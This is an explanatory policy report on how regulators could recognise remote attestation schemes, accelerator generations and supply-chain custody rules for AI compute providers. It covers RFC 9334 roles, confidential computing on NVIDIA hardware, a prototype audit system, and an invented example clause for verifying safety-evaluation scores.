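# How regulators can specify attestation, hardware generations and supply chain practices for AI compute providers

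## What regulators ask of compute providers and how attestation works

A compute provider is an organisation that operates large numbers of AI chips, for its own use or for customers. Developers train and run the most capable AI models in compute providers' data centres, so governments that want to regulate those models have begun to ask the providers for information. To act on this information, a state has to decide which evidence it will accept. It can specify which attestation schemes it recognises, under which a machine sends a remote party a signed report of its own hardware and software. It can also specify which hardware generations, or families of chips with a common design, may produce these reports, and which supply chain practices companies must follow when they make, ship, install and repair the hardware. No state appears to have a complete regime of this kind for AI compute,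 although some parts of one are already in use in related fields.

### Compute providers as intermediaries

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) uses "compute provider" to mean any firm that makes computing resources available for developing or deploying AI. The paper prefers this term to "cloud provider" because "cloud" describes a business model, and some of the relevant hardware serves no outside customers. Meta, for instance, mainly supplies itself. If the rules covered only sales to outsiders, an AI company could escape them by classing its computing as internal. The definition excludes services that sell access to a finished model rather than to the underlying hardware. The largest firms it covers include Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle, Alibaba and Tencent. A single data centre may hold tens of thousands of accelerators, the chips built for AI calculations.

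Governments have long used private firms as regulatory intermediaries. Airlines check passengers' identities, keep records and refuse boarding in specified cases, and banks do much the same with customers and payments under money-laundering rules. Heim and colleagues propose a similar role for compute providers. Providers would secure their infrastructure, record how much computing each customer uses, verify customers' identities and some facts about their activities, and in some cases cut off customers who break the rules. The comparison is weakest where the provider and the AI developer are the same company or close partners, which is common among the leading developers. A provider that trains its own models would be reporting on itself rather than on a customer.

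### The claims a regulator would check

A regulator might want to check which chips a provider has, where they are, what software they run and how much computation someone has used. Providers already hold some of this evidence. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists chip-hours, accelerator types, network layout and power draw among the data they collect for billing and fraud detection, and rates such records as usable for monitoring today. Classifiers trained on similar data recognise AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures, but nobody has systematically tested whether they still work when a customer disguises the job. Power readings can reveal a large cluster, but on their own they cannot distinguish AI training from workloads such as climate simulation.

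Existing rules mostly lack an independent check on any of this. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps), and places extra duties on its developer. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required reports on large training runs and on clusters above 10²⁰ operations per second with fast internal networks, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The UK relies on voluntary agreements with developers. Ansari finds that the authorities in all three cases depend on compute figures supplied by the companies themselves.

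Documents and visual inspection are a poor substitute for attestation when the party holding the hardware wants to deceive, as a recent American smuggling case suggests. In March 2026 US prosecutors accused three men of sending AI servers to China without a licence, according to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*. A company in Southeast Asia had bought about $2.5 billion of servers at the men's direction. Prosecutors allege that the group filled a warehouse with thousands of non-working replicas for the manufacturer's own audit. Before a Commerce Department inspection, two of those involved allegedly used a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers onto the replicas. One defendant, Ting-Wei Sun, has since pleaded guilty to four counts, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme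 to divert AI servers* (2026). Another, Wally Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, denies the charges, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026). The case concerns export control, not a compute provider's duties to an AI regulator, but an inspector who counts boxes and reads labels would face the same difficulty in any data centre. A replica with no working chip inside could not have answered a cryptographic challenge.

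*Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI models in use, distinguishes monitoring, which gives a regulator an account of what happened, from verification, which gives it grounds for believing the account. Billing records and power readings are used for monitoring. Remote attestation, in which a machine proves its state to a distant party, is a form of verification and matters most for claims about software. Heim and colleagues judged in 2024 that a provider could not confirm whether a customer had run a particular model evaluation without direct access to the customer's code and data, but they expected further research to change that.

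### Three meanings of "attestation"

The word already has two other uses in regulation, and a loosely drafted rule could let one kind of attestation stand in for another.

A company officer attests by signing a statement. In a typical case, under the *Secure Software Development Attestation Form Instructions* (2024) from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, a software producer's chief executive, or an employee with authority to bind the company, declares "to the best of my knowledge" that the company follows a list of secure development practices. A wilfully false statement may be a crime. The producer may instead attach an assessment from an approved outside assessor. The government-wide requirement behind the form lasted until January 2026, when the White House Office of Management and Budget rescinded it in *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026). Individual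 agencies may still use the form.

An auditor attests by giving a professional opinion. *AT Section 101*, a standard from the board that oversees the auditors of US public companies (the PCAOB), applies when an accountant reports on a matter for which another party is responsible. The accountant must be independent and must evaluate the matter against criteria that are objective, measurable, complete and relevant. An auditor's opinion on a data centre would therefore require suitable criteria for data centres to exist already.

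A machine attests by signing a report of its hardware and the software it is running. From here on, "attestation" by itself means this machine-signed report.

A company officer who signs an attestation vouches for the company's conduct over time, at the risk of prosecution. An auditor weighs evidence and can notice something odd that nobody asked about. A machine's report covers the state of one device at roughly one moment, and if it is false, no one is liable unless the law makes the company that submitted it responsible. No single machine can show that the provider has no others, so that claim would still need an officer's signature, an auditor's visit or both.

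### Remote attestation step by step

Suppose a developer tells a regulator that it has run an agreed safety evaluation on a new model, using accelerators in a provider's cluster, and reports the score. The regulator wants proof that the evaluation ran unaltered, with the right model, test code and questions, and that the reported score is the true result. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) built a small working system to provide this kind of proof in *Attestable Audits*.

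The usual vocabulary for attestation comes from *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023), which the Internet Engineering Task Force published as RFC 9334. Its formal status is "informational", though people often call it an internet standard. It defines roles and messages and leaves data formats to other documents, so a regulator could borrow its terms for a rule but could not test a product against it.

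| Role in RFC 9334 | Task | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces evidence about its own state | The machines that run the evaluation |
| Endorser | Vouches for the attester's ability to measure and sign | The chip manufacturer |
| Reference value provider | Supplies known-good measurements | The manufacturer for firmware, the evaluation's author for test code and questions, the developer for the model |
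| Verifier | Checks the evidence under a written policy | A laboratory that the regulator appoints |
| Relying party | Acts on the verifier's result | The regulator |

One organisation may fill several of these roles. A manufacturer that endorses the chip, supplies the reference values and also runs the verifier is checking its own product, so a regulator may want a different organisation to run at least the verifier. RFC 9334 also defines a separate role, the verifier owner, for writing the verifier's policy. In a regulatory scheme, this policy would include the legal requirements.

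The evaluation runs inside a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor designed to protect code and data from the rest of the machine. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes this protection as holding even against the operating system and the hypervisor, the software that divides one computer into several virtual ones. The provider's staff control both and could otherwise alter the test while it ran. The environment also lets the developer keep its model private from the evaluation's author, and lets the author withhold the questions from a developer who might train the model on them.

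The verifier begins by sending a nonce, an unpredictable number used only once, which the machine must include in its signed report. This stops the provider from replaying an earlier report, but it does not establish when the machine took its measurements. Birkholz and colleagues point out that a machine may have recorded the values long before it signed them, for instance when it last started up. In the example, the verifier could require the machine to restart just before the evaluation.

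Measurement comes next. To measure a program is to compute its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one character of the input. Code in the chip's read-only memory measures the first piece of start-up software before running it, that piece measures the next, and so on up to the operating system. In the common design each measurement goes into a register that software can extend but cannot overwrite. If *r* is the old value, *c* the next component and H the hash function, the new value is

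*r*′ = H(*r* ‖ H(*c*)),

where ‖ means joining two strings end to end. The final value therefore depends on every component and on their order. Once the protected environment is running, the software inside it also hashes the model, the test code and the questions.

The chip then signs. In the design of Schnabl and colleagues the signature covers the register values together with the hashes of the model *M*, the test code *C* and the dataset *D*, and the result *R*. With the nonce *n* added, the signature has the form

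σ = Sign(*k*; *n*, *r*, H(*M*), H(*C*), H(*D*), *R*),

where *k* is a private key that software on the machine cannot extract. Because one signature covers all of these items, nobody can later attach the score to a different model or swap in easier questions. RFC 9334 calls the signed bundle "evidence".

A valid signature shows only that some key signed the bundle. The manufacturer therefore issues an endorsement, usually a certificate stating that this key belongs to a genuine chip of a particular type. The verifier checks the certificate with the manufacturer's public key, which it already holds.

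The verifier checks the signature and the nonce, then compares each measurement with its reference value. The policy may require an exact match, membership of an approved set or a value within a range. Only an exact match makes sense for the test code and the questions. For firmware, the low-level software that starts and controls the hardware, the policy would more likely list acceptable versions, and someone has to remove any version found to have a security flaw.

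The verifier signs its finding, called the attestation result, which can reach the regulator in two ways. In RFC 9334's passport model, the provider obtains the result from the verifier and can present it to any number of regulators. In the background-check model, the provider sends its raw evidence to the regulator, which forwards it to the verifier and receives the result. In both models, the result can take the same form whichever company made the chip, so a regulator with a small technical staff does not have to learn every manufacturer's format.

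The regulator decides whether to accept the declared score, order another run or open an inquiry. Under RFC 9334, the relying party treats a machine as non-compliant by default until a satisfactory result arrives. *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), from the Trusted Computing Group, an industry standards body, warns that attestation has no effect on security if the results go into a log that nobody reads. It also warns that a faulty attestation signal can cause hardware worth millions to be wrongly rejected, which is a reason to retest before imposing any penalty.

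### What a passing result covers

A large model runs on many accelerators, and each may have its own key and produce its own evidence. RFC 9334 treats such a cluster as a composite device, in which one lead attester collects the others' evidence, adds a description of the layout and sends everything to the verifier. The regulator's policy then has to state how many components must pass.

Schnabl and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping their prototype small. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks through a compressed version of an eight-billion-parameter model, using ordinary processors instead of accelerators. The model produced 1.84 tokens (word fragments) per second, compared with 202 on a conventional accelerator, and 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 instead of $0.12. The choice of processor explains most of the gap, since the protected environment itself only about doubled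 the cost. They expected a version on suitable accelerators to cost perhaps five times as much as unprotected computing. *Beyond Training* rates the wider technique of attested inference (running a finished model inside a trusted execution environment) as near-term, and says providers could meet a mandate within two or three years by adapting infrastructure they already sell.

Even when a result is flawless, the hash of the test code shows only which test ran, not whether it was a good one. The Trusted Computing Group therefore treats a software hash as meaningful only once it is tied to something like an audit. Incomplete coverage may be a bigger problem for a regulator. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) divides the checking of a provider's declarations into accuracy, adherence to policy and completeness, and shows that attestation helps much less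 with completeness. A provider can run an attested virtual machine that behaves correctly and start a second one on the same hardware that nobody has asked about.

Hidden work can add up even when it uses a small share of a data centre's computing power. Gloria Z imagines a data centre with 10,000 accelerators, each performing 10¹⁵ operations per second, of which 1% goes to hidden work. That 1% amounts to 10¹⁷ operations per second, which would reach 10²⁴ operations, a limit in a treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in 10⁷ seconds, or a little under four months. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) addresses the harder task of having a cluster's operator prove to an auditor that no undeclared workload ran on it. The method does not cover accelerators that the operator never declared.

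### What the signature rests on

Each check in the sequence relies on an earlier one, and the first relies on the root of trust, the component and key that everyone assumes are trustworthy. Birkholz and colleagues note that such components usually need a manufacturer's endorsement because no evidence exists about them. In the example, the root of trust consists of the start-up code in read-only memory and the signing key. If either is untrustworthy, the later checks will still pass.

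Anyone who holds a chip's signing key, or can certify a new one, can in principle produce a valid report of any measurement without possessing the chip, as Gloria Z explains. A dishonest provider with such a key could skip the safety evaluation, make up a good score and sign it. The verifier would still find the correct nonce, the correct hashes and a genuine certificate.

Whether a provider could obtain a key depends first on the chip's design. Birkholz and colleagues observe that physical possession of a device makes a number of attacks possible, so an owner may reasonably trust machines on its own premises and distrust machines elsewhere. A regulator is in the opposite position, because the machines are in the provider's building and the provider is the party with a motive to cheat. Some chips have circuits that protect against an attacker who opens the package or disturbs the power supply,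 while others offer little more than software isolation. Protected environments also vary in strength, and a weak one might let the operator interfere with an evaluation that started honestly. Chips of the same generation largely share these properties, and new software can fix only some of the defects. When regulators choose which generations may produce evidence, they are in effect deciding how trustworthy a signature has to be.

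A good design does not help if someone interfered with the key before the chip reached the data centre. Some manufacturers generate the key outside the chip and copy it in, so anyone with access to the generator, or to the path between the two, may be able to keep a copy. Others have the chip generate its own key, so the secret half never leaves it. The public half must still travel to the office that certifies it, and an attacker who substitutes another key on the way obtains a genuine certificate for a key the attacker controls. Birkholz and colleagues therefore require an unbroken chain of custody for the public key. Custody also matters after the device leaves the factory, and the Trusted Computing Group's questions for a cloud operator include whether an approved vendor made the device, whether the supply chain records account for it, and whether it is in the data centre where it should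 be.

The three specifications therefore depend on one another. If a state recognises a sound scheme but accepts any hardware that can take part in it, it will accept reports from chips whose keys an operator can extract. If it limits the hardware but ignores custody, a key copied from an excellent chip will defeat the restriction. If its rules on hardware and custody are careful but the scheme is lax, a genuine chip with an intact key can still produce an accurate report of the wrong thing, such as a measurement that omits the settings file controlling the evaluation.

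Most of the three specifications can be expressed in the verifier's policy, which contains the manufacturers' keys, the acceptable chip and firmware versions and the reference values. Custody requirements fit there least well, because a signed report has no field that could reveal whether a key was copied at the factory. That evidence has to come from shipping records, inspections and statements by officers and auditors. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of trusted execution environments for AI agents, finds that neither the research literature nor regulatory guidance yet specifies a standard bundle of attestation evidence for showing that a regulated system complied. A state that wrote all three specifications now would have to decide for itself what evidence to require.

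## The forms of attestation a rule could recognise

Different parts of a server measure and sign different things, so a rule that recognised "attestation" without naming the part would let a provider choose the form that reveals least. A rule could recognise four forms.

| Form | What it measures | Who signs | Who supplies reference values | What stays unproved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boot measurement with a Trusted Platform Module | The host's firmware and operating system at start-up | A key in the module, certified by the module's maker | Server maker, operating system vendor, sometimes the operator | Most accelerator firmware, and most activity after start-up |
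| Device identity (DICE, SPDM) | The firmware of one component | A key derived inside the component, certified by its maker | The component's maker | The customer's software, and which server holds the component |
| Confidential virtual machine (Intel TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, Arm CCA) | The processor's firmware and the virtual machine's starting contents | The processor, under a key certified by its maker | The processor's maker for firmware, the author of the software image for the rest | Other work on the same host, and anything loaded later that no measured program hashes |
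| Accelerator attestation (NVIDIA) | The accelerator's identity, firmware and security mode | A key fused into the chip at the factory | NVIDIA | Which model ran, and how much work the chip did |

For the safety evaluation in the running example, the regulator needs at least the last two forms together. The processor's report covers the test software, and the accelerator's report covers the chip that does most of the arithmetic.

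### Boot measurement and device identity

A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a small security chip on the motherboard, or equivalent firmware inside the processor. It holds the start-up registers and signs them together with the verifier's nonce. A mismatch in the final hash doesn't show which component differs, so the host also sends a log with the hash of each component. The verifier recomputes the chain of hashes from the log and checks that the last value equals the signed one. If the host changed, dropped or reordered an entry, the result would differ, so the log needs no separate signature.

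Most recent servers have a TPM, so TPM attestation is the easiest form to require soon. It suits claims about the host, such as which operating system it started. But an accelerator runs its own firmware, most of which the TPM never measures. The TPM's certificate also identifies only the TPM, not the server containing it. Unless the server's maker has certified which TPM belongs to which server, a provider could answer from a compliant machine instead of the one the regulator asked about.

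Accelerators and network cards rarely carry a TPM. Many use the Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE), a Trusted Computing Group design in which a chip derives its keys from its firmware and a secret *s* installed at the factory. At start-up, fixed logic computes the first layer's value, *d*₁ = F(*s*, H(*f*₁)), where *f*₁ is the first layer of firmware, H is a hash function and F is a one-way function. It then blocks access to *s* until the next reset. Each layer makes a signing key from its own value and computes the next layer's value in the same way, so *d*₂ = F(*d*₁, H(*f*₂)). Altering the first layer changes its key, which then no longer matches the one the manufacturer certified. If someone alters a later layer, the layer before it issues a certificate recording the new hash, so the verifier can see the change.

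The Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), from the industry body DMTF, defines the messages a host uses to request a component's certificates and signed measurements and to open an encrypted session with it. SPDM only carries the measurements, so the verifier also needs reference measurements to compare them with. For its network cards, NVIDIA publishes device certificates online and supplies reference measurements in CoRIM, a common format for this data.

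### Confidential virtual machines

A confidential virtual machine is a trusted execution environment large enough to hold a whole operating system. Intel's version is Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), AMD's is SEV-SNP, and Arm's is the Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA). In each, the processor or its trusted firmware measures the virtual machine as it is set up and later produces a signed report. The software inside can add 64 bytes of its own to the report, which is enough for one hash covering the nonce, the model, the test code, the questions and the score.

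What the launch measurement covers depends on how the virtual machine is built. In *C8s* (2026), a design for running confidential workloads across many servers, it covers the firmware, the kernel, the initial file system and the ordinary programs. A less careful build might load its programs later from an unmeasured disk, and the report would then be the same whatever the disk contained. TDX and CCA provide extra registers for later measurements, while SEV-SNP designs usually add a software TPM inside the virtual machine for this purpose. A rule should therefore require the measurement to extend at least as far as the program that hashes the model and the test.

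Intel and AMD can say which versions of their own firmware are acceptable, but they can't do this for the evaluation software, which they have never seen. The software's author has to publish the expected hash and instructions for rebuilding the same image from source code. Without those instructions, the verifier can check that the software matches the author's hash but not that the hash matches the published code.

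Arm licenses its designs to other firms, so the company that makes the chip provides the signing key. Support for CCA varies among Arm-based chips. According to an answer on NVIDIA's developer forum (*Does the Grace CPU support Arm CCA?*), the company finished designing its Arm-based Grace processor before Arm had fully settled CCA. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) names only Intel and AMD processors as suitable hosts for confidential computing on those two generations. A server that pairs Blackwell accelerators with Grace processors would then lack the processor's half of the evidence, even though the accelerators support confidential computing.

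### Accelerator attestation

NVIDIA introduced confidential computing with its Hopper generation (the H100 and H200) and has kept it in Blackwell (the B200 and B300) and Rubin. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe the setup sequence. The chip runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed. The driver, inside a confidential virtual machine, opens an SPDM session with the accelerator and agrees encryption keys with it. Attestation comes next and must succeed before programs may use the accelerator.

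The evidence then consists of two reports. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a TDX report on the virtual machine combined with NVIDIA's report on the accelerator. NVIDIA's report is quite narrow. According to *EnclaveX* (2026), a relying party can verify that NVIDIA made a Hopper chip and that the chip is in confidential mode. The name or hash of the model has to come from the processor's side.

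NVIDIA designed the scheme for customers who want to know that a machine is safe before sending it secrets. Attestation therefore typically happens once, at start-up, according to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* (July 2026). A regulator would want another attestation report when the evaluation ends, because the score doesn't exist until then.

Performance is no longer a strong objection for inference. NVIDIA measured throughput losses of 1.0% to 7.5% on a B300 server. Two months earlier, Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, had measured losses of 13% to 27% on the same type of accelerator. They traced most of the loss to software that moves data between the processor and the accelerator in many small pieces, and changing one setting closed 57% of the gap in their main test. Their B300 figures mostly come from single runs, and NVIDIA tested its own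 product with software tuned for it, so a provider's loss could fall anywhere between the two sets of results.

There is little evidence of a rival to NVIDIA's attestation scheme. VentureBeat discussed an AMD alternative alongside NVIDIA's newest platform in January 2026, but *C8s*, *EnclaveX* and Yin and Wang all use NVIDIA accelerators, and AMD appears in the first two only as a maker of processors. Google and Amazon run large numbers of accelerators of their own design, which a rule written around NVIDIA's report format would exclude. A rule should therefore state what an attestation must prove and accept NVIDIA's scheme as one way of proving it.

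### *Attestable Audits* as a test

Schnabl and colleagues built the closest published match to the running example, a prototype whose protocol has three steps. In the optional first step, a protected environment compresses the model and signs a record linking the hash of the original to the hash of the compressed version.

The second step is the audit. The environment starts from a public software image, creates an encryption key and attests that the key belongs to it. The developer and the auditor each check that attestation before encrypting their material to the key, so neither has to reveal its secrets to the other. The environment runs the test in a sandbox, which stops hostile code in the model or the test from interfering with the measurements. It then publishes the signed result in a transparency log, a public record intended to make later changes visible.

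The third step happens when someone uses the model. A protected environment checks the loaded model against the log and returns a signed record that links the model, the prompt, the response and the audit score. This would help a regulator check whether the model now serving customers is the one that passed.

The team ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, compressed to four bits per weight, on four processor cores in Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's form of protected environment. For comparison, they ran a 16-bit version on an NVIDIA L40S accelerator without protection.

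| Measure | Compressed model in the enclave | 16-bit model on the accelerator |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test | 51.4% | 58.9% |
| Similarity of summaries to reference texts (BERT score) | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| Toxic outputs on ToxicChat | 2.4% | 2.6% |

The enclave correctly attested the compressed version's score, which was 7.5 points below the larger version's. On a test of dangerous knowledge, that gap would make the tested model look safer than the one the developer intends to sell. A regulator should require the test to run on the deployed version, or limit how much compression may change the score.

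The paper's headline figure, 21.7 times the cost of inference on an accelerator, is for an unprotected processor. Inference in the enclave costs about 48 times as much as on an accelerator, though accelerators with confidential computing are now on sale, so a processor-only test is unnecessary.

Dependence on the vendor is harder to remove. Everyone who relies on the result has to trust Amazon, which both supplied the protected environment and ran the data centre, so under a compute regulation the provider would be vouching for itself. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the audit separately on several vendors' hardware and letting each party decide which attestation to believe. This would increase confidence in the score but make the model and the questions less secure, because a flaw in any one of the environments could expose them. The published protocols also omit replay prevention,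 which Schnabl and colleagues note a real deployment would need.

### Coverage across many accelerators

NVIDIA's Protected PCIe mode supports confidential computing across all eight accelerators in an H100 or H200 server. Attestation covers the accelerators and the four switches connecting them, but traffic between the accelerators over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast internal connection, stays unencrypted. NVIDIA had already released this mode when Ansari wrote in April 2026 that confidential computing on accelerators did not yet support work spread over several of them, so the statement was out of date for single servers. Ansari relied on earlier work by Petrie and colleagues, who expected support in a later generation.

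Blackwell hardware can encrypt that traffic, although the software came later. In August 2025 NVIDIA's *Trusted Computing Solutions Release Notes* listed the B200 for single-accelerator use. A user in the forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* later confirmed that an eight-accelerator B200 system worked with the 590 driver. By mid-2026 NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms* listed the B200 for multi-accelerator use, and the company's July article gave a limit of eight accelerators for both the B200 and the B300.

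Outside testing has confirmed only part of this. In May 2026 Yin and Wang ran a confidential virtual machine on two B300 accelerators, which exchanged data at 510 gigabytes per second. Four accelerators started correctly and reported healthy connections, but a software problem prevented the team from running a workload on them, and a bug on the host blocked the eight-accelerator test. NVIDIA's own July benchmark almost certainly used at least two accelerators, because its model had 397 billion parameters at roughly one byte each, or about 397 gigabytes, and a single B300 holds 288.

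With Rubin, NVIDIA has moved the unit of protection from the server to the rack. It describes the Vera Rubin NVL72 as a single security domain of 72 accelerators and 36 processors, and lists the rack as in full production. The evidence for protection at this scale comes from the company. Its engineers Nertney and Gilson (2026) called attesting dozens of chips as one system a challenge in the summary of a June 2026 conference talk. They listed binding separate components as an open problem, because an attacker might relay or substitute a report from a genuine chip in another machine.

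As of December 2026, attestation covers eight accelerators in a server on supported Hopper and Blackwell systems and, according to NVIDIA, 72 in a rack. Ansari's broader point still holds for the largest training runs, which use thousands of accelerators. A cluster of 10,000 would produce 1,250 sets of evidence from eight-accelerator servers, or about 139 from full racks, and somebody would have to show that all the machines took part in the same job. Nertney and Gilson mention an NVIDIA solution for several machines but give no details in the summary. Yin and Wang left the networks between servers for future work.

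Even inside one server, the operator controls some things that the evidence does not cover. On the B300, host software called Fabric Manager sets up the connections between accelerators. Yin and Wang found that a customer could check each accelerator and the health of its connections, but not the Fabric Manager program, its settings or the routing tables that decide where traffic can go. Customers may be content to trust their provider with this, but a regulator checking the provider has less reason to.

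### Total compute and undeclared chips

The total computation in a training run is

*C* = Σᵢ ∫ *u*ᵢ(*t*) *p*ᵢ d*t*,

where the sum runs over all accelerators, *p*ᵢ is the peak speed of accelerator *i* and *u*ᵢ(*t*) is the share of that speed it delivers to the run at time *t*. A valid report establishes what one accelerator is, and hence its peak speed, and what state it was in at one moment. It leaves open how many others there were, how hard they worked and for how long. Suppose 10,000 accelerators with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second run at 40% of it. They pass the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations after 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days. The reports from start-up would be identical if the run had ended after one week or continued for ten.

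Chips could in principle count the operations they perform. Ansari notes that the H100 already has counters for arithmetic operations and considers adapting them the cheapest way to meter use, though weak against a determined cheat. But Nertney and Mandakolathur report that NVIDIA disables its performance counters in full confidential mode because they could reveal what a customer is doing, so a provider cannot simply turn on both features today. An attested training program could instead count its own operations, but only on the machines where it ran.

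Attestation can establish a minimum number of accelerators but never a maximum. A thousand valid reports under a thousand different device keys show that at least a thousand accelerators exist, but the verifier cannot detect an accelerator that sends no report. NVIDIA supports confidential computing only if every accelerator on a host is in confidential mode, and it requires multi-accelerator workloads to place all the host's accelerators in one virtual machine, which would leave none on that server for hidden work. But the signed report does not show whether these conditions of support were met, and Yin and Wang ran two separate virtual machines on one B300 server at the same time.

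A regulator looking for missing chips needs a registry compiled by someone other than the provider. If the manufacturer's records showed 12,000 accelerators delivered and the verifier received attestations from only 10,000, the provider would have to account for the other 2,000. Ansari rates such registries as feasible in the near term and physical inspection as possible now. Chips bought second-hand or through an intermediary could still go uncounted.

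### Choosing the verifier

The chip vendor knows the hardware best and usually learns of flaws first. NVIDIA already runs one service for verification, one for reference values and one that reports whether certificates remain valid, according to *NVIDIA Attestation*, a summary of the company's documentation. If a regulator accepted the verification service's results, NVIDIA would be checking its own product, and the providers under examination are its customers. NVIDIA cautions on its product page that confidential computing "does not certify a workload by itself".

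Providers could verify their own machines cheaply and without sending evidence outside the building. That is useful for finding faults before a submission, but a provider with something to hide would approve itself. In a newer arrangement, the AI developer does the verification. Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026) reported that on 21 October 2026 NVIDIA launched Confidential Bare Metal, which lets developers run models on dedicated servers in other companies' data centres. The developer operates and verifies the environment and does not have to trust the provider. In the running example, however, the developer's score is what is in doubt.

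An independent laboratory has neither interest, provided the companies it checks do not choose it or set its fee. It would not have to use NVIDIA's online service, because NVIDIA also supplies a verifier that others can run themselves. It would still need NVIDIA's certificates and reference values, and a late update could make it reject good machines. Checking several vendors would cost more because, as Nertney and Gilson found, implementations are inconsistent across the industry and the standards for verification policy have gaps.

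The regulator could verify the evidence itself and would have no commercial clients to answer to, but it would need scarce engineers and a service that was available whenever a provider had to submit evidence. It seems better for the regulator to write the policy, have an appointed laboratory apply it, and recheck a sample of the laboratory's work. Signed evidence makes rechecking easy, because a second verifier with the original files can repeat the verification without the provider's help.

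No choice of verifier helps if the provider can forge the evidence. *Beyond Training* rates none of its twenty mechanisms as adequate against a highly capable state that operates the machines itself.

### An example clause

The following clause is invented, as are its time limits. It covers only the safety evaluation.

> (1) A developer that reports a score on the required safety evaluation must submit an attestation result showing that the approved test code, run on the approved questions and the declared model, produced that score inside a recognised confidential virtual machine. The result must also show that every accelerator the virtual machine used was of a recognised type and in confidential mode. (2) The verifier must issue a new random challenge for each evaluation. The provider must then reset the accelerators and launch a new virtual machine, with the challenge in the launch data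 that the processor signs. The accelerators' reports must contain the same challenge. The verifier must receive the final evidence within 72 hours of issuing the challenge. The result lapses after 90 days, or as soon as the developer changes the model. (3) Only a laboratory appointed by the regulator, and independent of the developer, the provider and the chip manufacturers, may act as verifier. (4) The verifier must use the reference values on the regulator's list on the day it checks the evidence. Manufacturers propose the values for firmware, and the evaluation's author proposes those for the software image, test code and questions. The developer declares the model's hash. (5) The provider and the verifier must each keep the original evidence, certificates, logs and reference values for five years. (6) The result is not evidence of the total computation used to train the model, or of the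 number of accelerators the provider holds.

Suppose a provider launches a virtual machine on 5 January using firmware on the approved list, and the regulator removes that firmware version from the list on 10 February. When the verifier issues a challenge on 2 March, the provider skips the restart, runs the evaluation in the virtual machine from January and returns a report containing the new challenge. The hardware is genuine, the signatures are valid and the score is real, but the launch measurement is eight weeks old.

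A clause that required only a nonce would treat this report as fresh, and the report would pass if the clause also let the verifier use the reference values in force at launch. The draft rejects the report under paragraph 4 because the firmware is no longer acceptable, and under paragraph 2 because the processor fixed the launch data in January, so that data cannot contain the March challenge. The paragraph 2 check matters even when the firmware is still approved, since a January measurement cannot show changes made to the running system in the weeks that followed.

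TDX, SEV-SNP and CCA all have a launch field that could hold the challenge. The restart should not take long. On their B300 server, Yin and Wang needed 10 to 20 seconds to assign a group of accelerators to a virtual machine. Loading a model of about 120 billion parameters took 287 seconds with standard software and 8.4 seconds with their improved loader. A delay of a few minutes is tolerable before an evaluation but would be much more disruptive during a months-long training run, so a clause on training would need a different test of freshness, such as repeated reports from the running program.

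The draft is weakest when the report is recent but the model has changed. If the developer retrains the model a week after passing, the result lapses under paragraph 2, but the regulator will not know unless the developer tells it. The third step of Schnabl and colleagues' protocol would mostly solve this problem by tying each response to the hash of an audited model. Until providers can offer that for models spread over many accelerators, the regulator would need a company officer to declare, under penalty, that the model in service is still the one that passed.

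## How a state gives a technical scheme legal recognition

The example clause above accepts evidence only from a "recognised" confidential virtual machine and accelerators of a "recognised" type. Recognition is a legal decision that evidence from a given scheme counts as showing compliance. The state has to settle who makes that decision, what test they apply and what a vendor can do about a refusal.

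### Five drafting techniques

In a hypothetical case, a start-up sells an accelerator with its own attestation scheme. The chip generates its signing key internally, and an independent laboratory failed to extract the key in three months of trying. The design is sound, but no regulator has looked at it. A compute provider wants to install 5,000 of the chips and submit their attestation reports as evidence.

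| Technique | Typical wording | Result for the start-up |
|---|---|---|
| Closed list | "Evidence must come from a product in Schedule 1." | Excluded until someone amends the schedule |
| Published standard | "The scheme must conform to standard X, 2026 edition." | Accepted if the standard fits its design and a laboratory can test for it |
| Performance criteria | "The operator must be unable to extract the signing key." | Free to apply at once, but has to convince whoever judges |
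| Assurance levels | "Reports on training runs need a Level 3 scheme." | Can enter at a low level and move up |
| Presumption of compliance | "A certified scheme satisfies this section unless the regulator shows otherwise." | Can comply without a certificate, but has to prove its case |

With a closed list of accepted schemes, a provider can know whether it will comply before it places a large order, and a regulator can apply the list without engineers. But a closed list is also the technique most likely to exclude a sound scheme. A list drawn up today might include only NVIDIA's. If the list is part of the statute, a start-up with a new scheme has to wait for the legislature to amend it. If the regulator controls the list, the start-up needs a right to apply, a deadline for the decision and written reasons for any refusal. Otherwise, the list will protect whichever vendor was listed first.

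Referring to a standard keeps technical detail out of the law, but a suitable standard has to exist, and RFC 9334 provides only a vocabulary. US federal rules can adopt only a fixed edition of an outside standard, so regulators need a new rule each time the standard is revised. A rule that follows whatever edition is current avoids that delay, but it also lets a private committee change the law.

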